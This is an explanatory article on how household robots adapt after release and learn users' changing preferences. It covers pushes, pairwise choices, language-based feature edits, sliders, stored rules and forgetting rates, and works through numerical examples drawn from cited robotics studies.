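# Robots that adapt after release: learning from users' feedback and acting on their reports

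## What does it mean for a robot to adapt after release?

Most robots that learn do so before they are sold. The maker collects examples of the work, trains software on them, tests the result and ships it. The software then stays the same until the maker sends an update. Adaptation after release means any later change in a robot's behaviour that responds to its users or the conditions in which they use it. Some changes happen inside the robot within seconds, while others take a company months. The subject matters more in practice as general-purpose robots head for private homes. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that the Norwegian-American company 1X planned to place its humanoid NEO in American homes in late 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Human operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own.

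### One robot over a year

Suppose a woman buys a household robot in January. It carries the laundry, loads the dishwasher and clears the living-room floor, and it does these jobs well. In March she injures a knee. She can no longer reach the laundry basket without pain when the robot sets it on the floor, as it always has, so she wants it on the table. In June a baby arrives. The robot has never handled baby bottles, and it now shouldn't load the dishwasher while the baby naps. By October the sofa is against the opposite wall to make room for a playpen. The woman's knee has healed and the table is full of baby things, so she wants the basket on the floor again. A motor in the robot's right arm has also weakened, but nobody has noticed.

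The robot's software has not changed since January, but its room, arm and owner have. It now does its job worse because its training suited them as they were before.

The central piece is the *policy*, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction, into its next action. In *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a policy takes in camera images, the state of the robot's joints and sometimes a one-sentence instruction, and predicts the next stretch of movement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting a policy from human demonstrations. The simpler way is to copy them. Someone performs the task many times, and the policy learns which action goes with which situation. The other way is to work out the *reward function* behind the demonstrations, a numerical score for behaviour that the robot then tries to maximise. A reward function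 for laundry might give points for a basket that arrives upright and deduct some for every second the task takes.

The choice between copying a policy and learning a reward function matters once the owner changes her mind. A copied policy records what people did but not why, whereas a reward function has a term that somebody can raise or lower. But several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. A person who puts the basket on the table may be sparing her knee or avoiding a wet floor, and the two reasons lead to different behaviour when the floor is dry.

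Many recent robots run a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes from this term systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings from many robots. Then they *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller set of data from one kind of robot or one set of tasks. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) says that this last stage fits the model's output to a particular machine's joints and their limits. After fine-tuning, the developers normally freeze the network.

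### What changes, and how much it hurts

A frozen policy is dependable only in situations that its training data covered densely, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that even minor shifts, hard to distinguish from normal conditions, can take it outside them. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a September 2026 survey by Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, groups new objects, new tasks and shifting user needs together as parts of a changing world. For someone who lives with a robot, it is useful to separate changes in the robot's surroundings, its body, its task and its user's preferences, because each needs a different fix.

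Of the changes a robot may face after release, changes in its surroundings are the best measured. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language-action model called GR00T N1.5 through simulated kitchen jobs such as washing lettuce and stacking bowls. They ran each episode once undisturbed and again from the same start with one thing altered. The undisturbed robot succeeded 73.8% of the time. Shifting its starting position by roughly 10 centimetres and turning it by roughly 10 degrees lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. Dimming the lights to 40% made no clear difference, while heavily blurring the camera images reduced success to zero. These results cover only jobs the model was good at, because Wang and colleagues screened sixteen and kept the four in which it passed at least 12 of 20 trials.

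The effect also occurs on real robots. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested an arm running π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. The arm had succeeded in 95% of its pick-and-place trials in the workspace where its developers fine-tuned it. After the team moved the arm's base, it succeeded in 10 of 30 trials with an object it had trained on and 2 of 30 with a new object. All the failures were missed grasps.

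Things can also move while the robot is working, as they will once the baby crawls. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed one thing partway through simulated tasks, and all fourteen policies they tested lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points. Moving the target or its destination caused some of the largest drops. This is partly because many policies commit to several movements before they take in a new image, but shortening that interval did not eliminate the loss.

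A change in the robot's body is harder to spot, because a worn motor looks like a healthy one. The policy plans the right route and sends the same commands as before, but the arm falls short. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested five frozen policies in simulation under eleven such physical changes, including weakened joints and loads not visible to the camera. On average, the policies succeeded in only 27.8% of trials.

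New tasks, such as handling the baby's bottles, are even harder to adapt to. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that success dropped to nearly zero when the target was replaced with a different category of object, even for a policy that had gone through extra trial-and-error training. More practice of the same kind did not help, and the paper concludes that the robot needs new demonstrations or time with the new object.

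### Failing at the job, or doing the wrong job well

A change in preferences differs from the other three changes because the robot may be working perfectly. Dropping the laundry basket is an error, but a robot that sets it neatly on the floor in March is doing what it learned to do, even though the owner no longer wants that. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines misalignment as a question of whether a robot *should* do something in a stakeholder's eyes, as opposed to whether it *could*. Its example is a robot that picks up a bag of chips, as asked, but crushes the chips.

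Ordinary success rates don't show whether a robot did a task the way its user wanted. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark that scores task completion and respect for preferences separately. It defines a preference as a constraint on how a robot reaches a goal, for example putting a mug on the table with the handle facing outward. Each completed run scores 0, 25%, 75% or 100% for respecting the preference. With no training on preferences, π0.5 completed 97.5% of the tasks with a preference about path and 100% of those with a preference about technique, but its preference scores were 24% and 25%. The instructions stated the preferences explicitly, and the preferences did not change during the test, so owners whose wishes change or go unstated have reason to expect worse results.

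Fine-tuning on examples brought the overall preference score to about 82%. When Li and colleagues changed the layout of the room but kept the same tasks and preferences, the score fell to 28%, mostly because the robot stopped completing the tasks. This matters for the October household, where the sofa has moved, the basket rule has changed and the arm is weaker, all at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that most adaptation methods handle one kind of shift at a time.

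They also point out that a robot can monitor its camera images for signs that the surroundings have changed, and can compare its movements with a model of its own body, but it has no clear signal that the person it serves now wants something else. Somebody has to tell the robot or its maker, which explains much of the interest in user feedback. Watching the person in the first weeks is a poor substitute for being told. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot, cites earlier work in which early behaviour with a new technology often differed substantially from settled use.

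### Three loops

What a user tells them can alter behaviour by three routes, which differ in speed and, more importantly, in who decides.

In the fastest kind of adaptation, the robot adjusts to its user within seconds or a minute or two, and the user decides on the change within limits the maker has set. In the experiments of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated arm and corrected it in words. Each correction updated the arm's reward function, and people saw the result in its next movement. Kwon and colleagues used a cruder method on their displaced arm. A person watched a failure and wrote one sentence, such as an instruction to "move down more" between the first and second seconds. A language model turned the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system added that nudge to the commands of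 the frozen policy. Successes rose from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 with the familiar object and from 2 to 24 with the new one. Kwon and colleagues wrote the sentences themselves, so the results don't show how well an untrained owner would do. The robot still never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, because it had no workable plan for those tasks and a nudge could not supply one.

The fast loop sometimes works without user input. The *RoboAda* method compares how far the arm moved with how far the policy commanded it to move, and considers three explanations: nothing has changed, the arm responds more weakly or with a constant offset, or its response depends on circumstances such as a load it has just picked up. If the arm moves only half the commanded distance, the method scales up the next commands to compensate. This raised the average success rate from 27.8% to 62.9% without retraining.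 The method could help with the worn motor in the owner's robot, but not with learning where she wants the basket.

The maker runs the second loop. Over hours to weeks, engineers gather recordings, corrections and operators' interventions from robots in use, retrain the shared policy, and send the new version to every robot that runs it. This practice is known as fleet learning. Training can be quick. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system called HIL-SERL in which a human operator corrected robot arms as they practised, and the arms mastered dexterous tasks in one to two and a half hours. Selecting the data and testing the result take additional time. The maker decides which recordings to use, what counts as success and when a version is ready. The owner supplies evidence but has no say in these decisions, and an update that suits most households may undo something that hers relied on.

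Over months, the maker can also redesign the product, for example by adding a stronger motor, a longer arm or a new button, or by removing a task from what the robot will attempt. Managers and engineers decide what to change, and users influence them through complaints, returns and purchases. An older essay, Interconnects' *Can robots be autonomous and unintelligent?*, describes how iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, moved two-thirds of its engineers to software and human-robot interaction. The company had concentrated on cleaning floors more reliably, but its chief executive had come to think that this wasn't enough to keep customers engaged.

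Feedback handled in the wrong loop does harm or is wasted. If the maker responded to the knee injury by retraining every robot to put baskets on tables, the change would annoy users with healthy knees. If a robot keeps dropping bottles and its owner corrects it every evening, she is doing work that the maker should do for all households.

### When does a change count as self-evolution?

Nguyen and colleagues focus on one kind of adaptation, which they call self-evolution. They describe a robot in use by its state, which consists of its policy, perception, memory, way of planning tasks and model of its own body. This state stays fixed while the robot acts, over milliseconds to seconds. Over hours to months, an update procedure uses the current state and the experience since release to produce a new state. The goal is to maximize the robot's usefulness over its whole life, minus penalties for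 changing faster than anyone can verify and for losing old skills. Each update must also pass safety checks.

An update must meet three criteria. It must be driven by experience (the robot's own attempts, data it has generated or human feedback) and address a specific limitation. It must be persistent, changing the robot's state and not only its immediate behavior. It must also be autonomous, which means the robot needs its own mechanism for starting to explore, reflect or reconfigure itself.

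Several useful things fail this test. The one-sentence correction is replayed, not learned, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge, and a person has to start it. A maker's patch lasts and may well draw on users' experience, but engineers initiated it. A remembered setting comes closer to passing. *AdaHome* (2026) presents a smart-home assistant, not a robot, that stores its user's preferences and revises them when they change; in tests it caught up with every change, after 2.6 exchanges on average. Nguyen and colleagues define the state to include memory, so a stored preference can count as persistent. But if the owner simply enters "basket on the table", the robot has not initiated the change.

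The third criterion, that the robot must initiate the change itself, is the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues themselves allow for "passive" self-evolution, which only outside data and control set off, and this is hard to reconcile with the criterion. In their own classification, eight of the nine entries under self-learning are passive. Autonomy seems to be a matter of degree rather than a requirement, and an owner has little reason to want much of it in her robot. When a preference is an explicit input to the policy, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, people can change it without retraining, inspect it and reverse it. One humanoid they describe takes its limit on contact force as such an input, from 5 newtons, gentle enough to hold a balloon, to 15, enough to help someone stand up. A woman with a bad knee could choose the higher setting and later go back to the lower one.

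## How does a robot learn what one person wants?

A force limit that the owner can set works well for a wish that the maker foresaw. Most wishes have no such setting, so the robot has to infer them from what people do, such as pushing its arm, choosing between two movements, or complaining in a sentence. Researchers have built methods on each of these kinds of feedback, and most of the methods share one piece of mathematics.

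### Preferences as weights

Picture a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. Its software describes every possible path by a few measurements, which researchers call *features*. The average height of the cup above the table could be one, and the length of the path another. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features:

R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here φ (phi) is the list of features and θ (theta) is the list of weights. A positive weight rewards more of a feature and a negative weight penalises it. In this model, two people who want their coffee carried differently have the same features but different weights, so the robot learns what someone wants by estimating θ. A planning program then searches for the path with the highest R.

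A feature can be anything the robot can compute, from the tilt of the cup to the output of a neural network, so the sum is less restrictive than it looks. The approach requires a robot that plans using a reward function, since a copied policy has no θ to adjust.

### Learning from a push

People who work next to a robot arm sometimes push it. The usual controller makes the arm yield like a spring and then return to its planned path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that this discards information. Someone who presses the arm down probably does so because the cup it is carrying is too high, and if the arm springs back up, they have to keep pressing until the task is over.

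Their method takes a push at one moment and works out the whole path that the person seems to want. It bends the planned path at the point of contact, carries the neighbouring points along and leaves both ends where they were. Then it compares the two paths and moves the weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets the size of the step. The robot replans with the new weights and continues the same movement, so the person sees the effect before the cup arrives.

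Suppose the planned path is 1.0 m long and keeps the cup 30 cm above the table. The person presses the arm down, so the corrected path runs at 10 cm. It is 1.2 m long because the cup has to dip and come up again. With α = 0.01, the height weight changes by 0.01 × (10 − 30) = −0.2 and the length weight by 0.01 × (1.2 − 1.0) = +0.002.

Suppose the robot started with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on length. It then scored its planned path at −1.0 and the lower, corrected path at −1.2, so it took the planned one. With the new weights of −0.2 and −0.998, the planned path scores about −7.0 and the corrected path about −3.2, so the robot keeps the cup low without further pushing. It has learned that lower is better, not that the cup should be at 10 cm, so it will go even lower as long as the path does not get much longer.

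The example mixes centimetres and metres, and what the robot learns depends too much on this choice of units. With both features in metres, the same push changes each weight by only 0.002, and the robot still prefers the high path. With both in centimetres, the length weight rises from −0.01 to +0.19, and the robot starts to favour detours. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a longer account of the same research, avoids this problem by scaling every feature to the range 0 to 1.

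Even with scaling, the update treats every change as intended. The person wanted a lower cup and got a longer path as a side effect, so the robot becomes slightly more tolerant of long paths. The 2021 work tests a variant that updates only the feature that changed most. In a simulation where the person kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their own body, this variant cut the corrections from an average of 5.24 time steps to 3.56. Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, the variant learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle from accidental changes but learned the height less well. Averaged over both tasks, the arm's actual paths were about equally good under either rule.

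The update gives approximately the most probable weights, assuming that people push towards paths they like better, push no harder than they need to, and have preferences not too far from the robot's starting guess. It also treats each push as independent of the one before. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops that assumption and interprets several corrections together, since a person may need more than one push to convey a single preference.

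In the original experiment, ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. The arm that learned needed less force and less contact time than an arm that sprang back, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it more predictable. One remarked that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". All ten had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them which path to aim for. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey a preference by pushing, but it did not test whether the robot could learn their own preferences.

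### Learning from choices

A push requires someone beside the robot who is strong enough to move it. Choosing takes less effort: the robot shows two ways of doing a task, often on video, and the person picks one. To learn from the answer, the robot needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where P is the probability that the person picks path A, and R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two paths under that person's weights. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for path A raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, thus allows for slips and makes them likeliest between options of nearly equal value.

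The two cup paths show how an answer changes the robot's estimate. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of owner equally likely. Both dislike long paths, with a weight of −1 per metre, but one also has a height weight of −0.2 while the other is indifferent to height. The owner who minds height picks the low path (10 cm) over the high one (30 cm) 98% of the time, and the indifferent owner does so 45% of the time. If the real owner picks the low path, the probability that she minds height rises from 50% to 68%. If she picks the high path, it falls to 4%.

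The robot can also choose what to ask next. The standard rule is to pick the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. The question about the cup yields about 0.29 bits, out of a maximum of one bit for a two-way choice. A choice between two paths of different lengths at the same height provides no information, because both kinds of owner would answer the same way.

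This rule can go wrong if the robot starts from a bad estimate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen. The person keeps well away from the hot stove but gives little thought to how near the knife comes to other people. The robot learns a misleading weight for that distance and has to use its early questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues' method first sorts the features, using statistical patterns in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. It keeps the estimates for features the person taught well, discards those for neglected features, and pushes those for irrelevant features towards zero. The robot then asks about the neglected features and tells the person which features to look at when answering. In simulation, the sorting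 improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the sorting and the explanations each improved the learned weights, and each helped more when combined with the other.

Users notice that a robot asking the most informative questions keeps learning about them without showing them better movements. The most informative options are those that tie under the robot's current estimate of what the person wants, and Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that such ties become mediocre as the estimate gets better. CMA-ES, an established search method, draws candidate movements at random from a bell-shaped distribution, has the person rank them, and shifts the distribution towards the favourites. Its candidates do get better, but they are often so similar that people struggle to tell them apart.

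Dennler and colleagues combined the two approaches in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It keeps the moving cloud but changes how the robot picks from it. The algorithm draws a large batch of candidate movements, sorts them into one cluster for each option it will show, and shows the movement at the centre of each cluster, so the options are both promising and visibly different. It learns from the user's ranking by treating it as a series of choices, first the best of all the options, then the best of the rest, and so on.

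The team first tested CMA-ES-IG on simulated users, with a hundred per setting who each ranked four options thirty times. With four features, plain information gain recovered the users' weights more accurately, averaging 0.93 against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, averaging 0.52 against 0.37. It also produced each question in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took over 6 seconds, a noticeable wait for a person. CMA-ES-IG offered better options at every number of features tested. In further simulations with a lunar lander, a car, robot faces and robot voices, Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never worse than its rivals by more than 0.03. Their averages for voices don't fit that claim, since CMA-ES-IG scored 0.80 and information gain 0.85.

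Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots by ranking three movements at a time. An arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made gestures meant to look happy, sad or angry. Participants rated how visibly each method adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.2, CMA-ES 4.7 and information gain 4.5. They found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES, at 5.5 against 4.9, but its lead over information gain in ease of use was not statistically significant. When they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst, CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

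These results measure how the teaching felt to participants. Their true weights can't be observed, so it remains open whether the handovers ended up closer to what they wanted. The method also depends on a stock of ready-made movements. For this study, the team sampled 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures, and a neural network condensed the handovers into four unnamed features and the gestures into six. People can rank movements without knowing what the features are, but ranking can't teach the robot a preference that none of the features captures.

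### When the robot has no feature for the wish

The same gap can make a correction harmful. Suppose the coffee robot knows only about height and path length, and its owner pushes the arm around her laptop. The height stays the same and the path gets longer, so the update makes the robot penalize longer paths less. Its next detour may well cross the laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that somebody had already supplied the right features.

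*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a method, FLEX, that lets users repair the list of features in words. Sentences determine which features count, and demonstrations then set the weights. When a user types a correction, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

- ADD: the model judges whether the existing features can account for the correction. If they cannot, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it.
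- GENERALIZE: the model works out the purpose behind the correction and widens any feature that is too narrow for it. Distance to the laptop may become distance to electronic devices.
- MASK: the model goes through the features one at a time and removes those that no longer matter.

The order is fixed because a new feature must exist before the model can widen it, and removal should happen only after every feature has its final form.

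A sequence of five scenes shows why a robot in long use might need all of these edits. The arm is carrying coffee for a user who wants it kept away from electronics. At first there is only a bowl on the table, and the user mistakenly tells the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds a bowl feature. Then a laptop appears, the user says not to spill on it, and FLEX adds a laptop feature. In the third scene the bowl and the laptop overlap, so one feature pulls the arm in while the other pushes it away. The user says to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes the bowl feature. Next, a phone overlaps with the laptop. The arm avoids both and the user is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for phones and is only avoiding the laptop. In the last scene the laptop is gone, and the arm no longer avoids the phone. The user objects, and FLEX widens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

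Twelve people, five of them new to robots, went through such sequences with FLEX and two other methods: ALGAE, which can only add features, and MFE, which starts from an exhaustive list of features and can only remove them. Besides the coffee task, they did one with a lit candle near paper and one with a bowling ball near glass and china. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding their intent, though not for ease of use.

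In simulation, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. The same happened in runs that used the participants' own sentences. The researchers attributed the decline to a buildup of irrelevant features, features that stayed too narrow, and overfitting to the latest scene. A method that can only add features can never drop the bowl, so one early mistake keeps distorting later paths. Broadening "laptop" to "electronics" is likewise impossible if the method can only remove features.

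The evidence has some gaps, because the researchers again told participants what to prefer and showed them a simulated arm. They used a simulation for safety, since some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. To test the method on a physical arm, they combined the participants' sentences with recorded expert demonstrations, but an owner at home has no such experts.

The language model also makes mistakes. In 105 separate trials of each operation, ADD went wrong 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would cause at least one wrong edit. The complete method did better than these error rates suggest, averaging at least 0.91 in each of seven simple navigation problems, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. Splitting the job into steps seems to help. When the model had to rewrite the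 whole list at once, it scored only 0.64 on a problem that needed just one new feature. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current one might well make fewer errors.

### Changing behaviour without retraining

FLEX relearns its weights after each edit. Other methods keep what the robot has learned and change only its inputs. One way is to let the user express a preference as a number, which the policy receives along with its camera images or joint positions. The policy has already been trained to act differently for different numbers. The humanoid with an adjustable limit on contact force works this way.

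In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a robot arm that painted. They gave the policy two extra inputs between 0 and 1, one for the brush's height and one for its angle. During training, the system changed both numbers at random partway through the task. It rewarded the policy when a second network could predict the numbers from the brush's position, and penalised it for failing or making no progress. The policy learned to trace a shape at any setting, so users could adjust the two inputs with sliders while the arm was painting.

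Twenty-three people painted a heart and a house in this way. They also tried choosing one of six preset styles beforehand, and steering the brush with a joystick while the robot assisted them. Of the participants, 82% agreed that the sliders gave them control, compared with 73% for the joystick and 30% for the presets. 83% preferred the sliders to the presets. The sliders also improved accuracy. Paintings in the preset styles sat slightly off the outline, probably because the bristles dragged, and people who could adjust the brush covered more of the line. But participants found the sliders much more mentally demanding than the presets, and some disliked looking back and forth between the screen and the robot.

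A vision-language-action model already takes instructions, so the user can write preferences into them. These preferences affect the robot's behaviour only if the model has been trained to follow them. In Li and colleagues' tests, π0.5 mostly ignored preferences in the instruction before fine-tuning.

Stored instructions spare the user from monitoring a slider. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, turned people's comments into rules that a robot can look up. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing for a meal in a kitchen and commented freely, in 4 to 226 words. A language model sorted the comments using a framework from occupational therapy, for example by whether someone wanted a slower robot because of a physical limitation or because speed frightened them. It then wrote a small decision tree for each of three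 settings: speed, distance from the user and how often the robot announces its actions. A tree might set a medium distance in general and a large one when the robot approaches the user's side.

Language models give different answers to the same request, so the system writes ten versions of the rules. A model from another company then picks the version with the fewest structural faults. If every version has faults, the system calls for a human reviewer. This check covers only the form of the rules, such as whether every branch ends in a valid setting. Well-formed rules can still misrepresent what the user wants, so Shankar and colleagues also asked occupational therapists to assess them. The therapists judged the rules safe and true to what users had said. Anyone can read the rules, and the robot's ordinary planner follows them within its existing limits.

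*Transforming Robot Programs Based on Social Context* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier system that needed even less from users, who gave a single score to each whole encounter with a robot. The robot's program was a chart of steps, such as arriving, making an announcement and saying goodbye. A search algorithm rearranged the chart to keep the sequences that people liked and cut those they disliked. Before accepting a change, it checked the new chart against fixed rules, for instance that the robot must not repeat an announcement once someone has acknowledged it. A score is quick to give but doesn't show which step was annoying, so the algorithm has to work that out by comparing encounters.

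### What the methods cost and what they cannot express

Shankar and colleagues timed three ways of asking the same ten people about their preferences. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and free comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Comparing pairs of behaviours took the full 30 minutes allowed, and participants got through only about 41 of the 153 pairs. Participants found the free comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though they took longer.

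This comparison puts pairs at a disadvantage, because the system worked through them exhaustively instead of choosing informative ones. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method that selects its questions, 25 people answered six per task. At the pace of Shankar and colleagues' participants, about 44 seconds a pair, six questions would take less than five minutes. Showing more options at once can also save time. Expert users in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) expressed 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they compared groups of behaviours instead of pairs. However, people still have to watch the movements before judging them. One round of three handovers in Dennler and colleagues' study lasted 27 seconds. Their simulated users completed thirty rounds, which a person would need 13.5 minutes just to watch.

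A push takes seconds, and a slider needs no teaching session, but both require the person's attention while the robot works. Sliders also take the maker time to set up. After training in simulation, Sheidlower and colleagues needed about three hours of fine-tuning to get theirs working on the real arm.

The methods also differ in what they leave out. A push shows where the arm should go but little about when, and Bajcsy and colleagues note that preferences about timing would need a different approach. Choices convey only preferences about how the options differ, so if both movements offer the cup from the left, the user can't use either choice to ask for it from the right. Sliders cover only what the designers thought of, and adding more could make the robot harder to use. The stored rules of Shankar and colleagues are similarly limited to settings such as slow, medium and fast. But a rule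 can attach a condition to a setting, whereas someone with a slider has to notice the condition and move the slider.

FLEX accepts almost any sentence but uses only part of its meaning. If a user says to stay "even further" from the laptop, FLEX uses the sentence to identify the laptop as relevant but not to set how much it matters, because only demonstrations set the weights. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works better for widely shared preferences than for unusual ones. The robot may therefore struggle to learn that an owner wants her coffee right beside the laptop, where she can reach it while typing.

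A stored rule is probably the best fit for the woman with the injured knee. "Put the basket on the table" takes a few seconds to say, and nobody has to retrain the robot. But the rule will still be in force in October, when she no longer wants it.

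## What should a robot do when a person's preferences change?

A robot can avoid acting on outdated wishes by letting old evidence fade. Suppose the woman's robot crosses the living room at 0.4 metres per second, which she used to like. Now that the baby crawls, she wants 0.2. Each time she sets the speed, the robot updates a running estimate of what she wants:

mₜ = (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁ + λxₜ

Here xₜ is the speed she just chose, mₜ₋₁ is the previous estimate, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest choice counts, much like α in the update after a push.

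With λ = 0.1, her first choice of 0.2 lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.38, and her second lowers it to 0.362. Each choice removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 0.2, so the robot needs 22 choices to close 90% of the original gap. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.30, 0.25, 0.225 and then 0.2125, so four choices are enough. If she sets the speed once a day, the robot with λ = 0.1 drives too fast around a crawling baby for about three weeks.

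The faster learner's estimate also fluctuates more. People don't choose exactly the same speed every time, and the estimate is a weighted sum of all their past choices, with weights λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on. If the random variation in each choice is independent, the long-run variance of the estimate's error is the variance of a single choice times the sum of the squared weights, which is λ/(2 − λ). This sum is about 0.05 for λ = 0.1 and 0.33 for λ = 0.5. If her choices typically vary by 0.1 m/s, the slow learner's estimate varies by about 0.02 and the fast learner's by about 0.06. If a visitor sets the speed to 0.2 m/s once while the owner still wants 0.4, the fast learner's estimate moves halfway to 0.2.

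People's answers to the same question can vary a good deal without any obvious cause. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions, with the details in a new order each time. Depending on the pair, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others were just inconsistent. Choices about a robot's speed may be steadier than moral judgements about strangers, but a robot that treated every reversal as a change of mind would often be wrong.

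The smart-home assistant *AdaHome* gives past choices less weight as they age, halving it about every seven days, and more weight if the earlier request resembles the present one. In simulated sequences of eight exchanges, *AdaHome* returned to the old preference after a temporary departure 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a system that updated its stored preference whenever the user departed from it. Weighting choices by age causes a problem after a long absence, though. *AdaHome* consults at most ten past choices, and after a month's holiday those ten together weigh about half as much as a single new one, so whoever gives the first instruction after the holiday effectively resets the preference.

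### Detecting a change, asking about it, or expecting it

A robot can also learn slowly by default and speed up when the evidence suggests a change. Engineers have long done this for models of a robot's own movement. *DOOMED* (2016) describes controllers that forget old data quickly when their errors are large and slowly when they are small. For the living-room robot, a simple version would restart the estimate whenever three choices in a row fall more than 0.1 m/s below it. If her choices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 300 choices and detects the real change after about four. It is as quick as the fast learner and almost as steady as the slow one, but the new estimate is less reliable at first because it rests on only three choices.

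No such rule can tell whether the change will last. A person might want the robot to move slowly for three days because a baby has started crawling or because they have a headache. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which concerns personal assistants rather than robots, analysed 1,554 records of how interest in one category developed over time. Continued engagement reinforced the interest in 77% of them, and the interest faded in 13%. Sudden spikes were hard to interpret because they could reflect a short-term need or the start of a lasting interest.

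A person's words can show whether a change in preference is lasting or temporary when their behaviour doesn't. "Go slowly today" and "go slowly from now on" lead to the same speed this afternoon but not next week. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lasting preferences and keeps temporary requests only for the current conversation. The team tested it on a real robot arm that made sandwiches. A user mentioned a dietary preference among unrelated remarks, the team restarted the program, and the user then said only "Make me a sandwich." All 24 steps the system ordered were correct. After a further conversation in which the user revised the preference, 20 of 24 were correct. With so few steps, the difference could be chance, though replacing a preference could plausibly be harder than storing one.

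The robot can also ask what the person wants, but asking before it acts may not be enough. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant simulated household and office tasks for 40 users, played by a language model, and changed each user's preferences partway through. After the change, a version that could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterwards succeeded in only 35.7% of new tasks, while a version with no memory succeeded in 44.8%. The first version asked only when it was unsure, and its outdated notes left it confident, so it didn't ask. A version that learned only from corrections succeeded in 68.3% of tasks, and one that used both questions and corrections succeeded in 68.8%. In a shopping test, however, asking alone did better than having no memory, by 56.0% to 27.0%.

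Liang and colleagues also prove that if every correction reveals the right answer, an assistant makes at most one mistake per change of preference. One mistake is acceptable if the robot puts a basket in the wrong place, but a robot that could move too fast near a baby should find out what the person wants before it acts.

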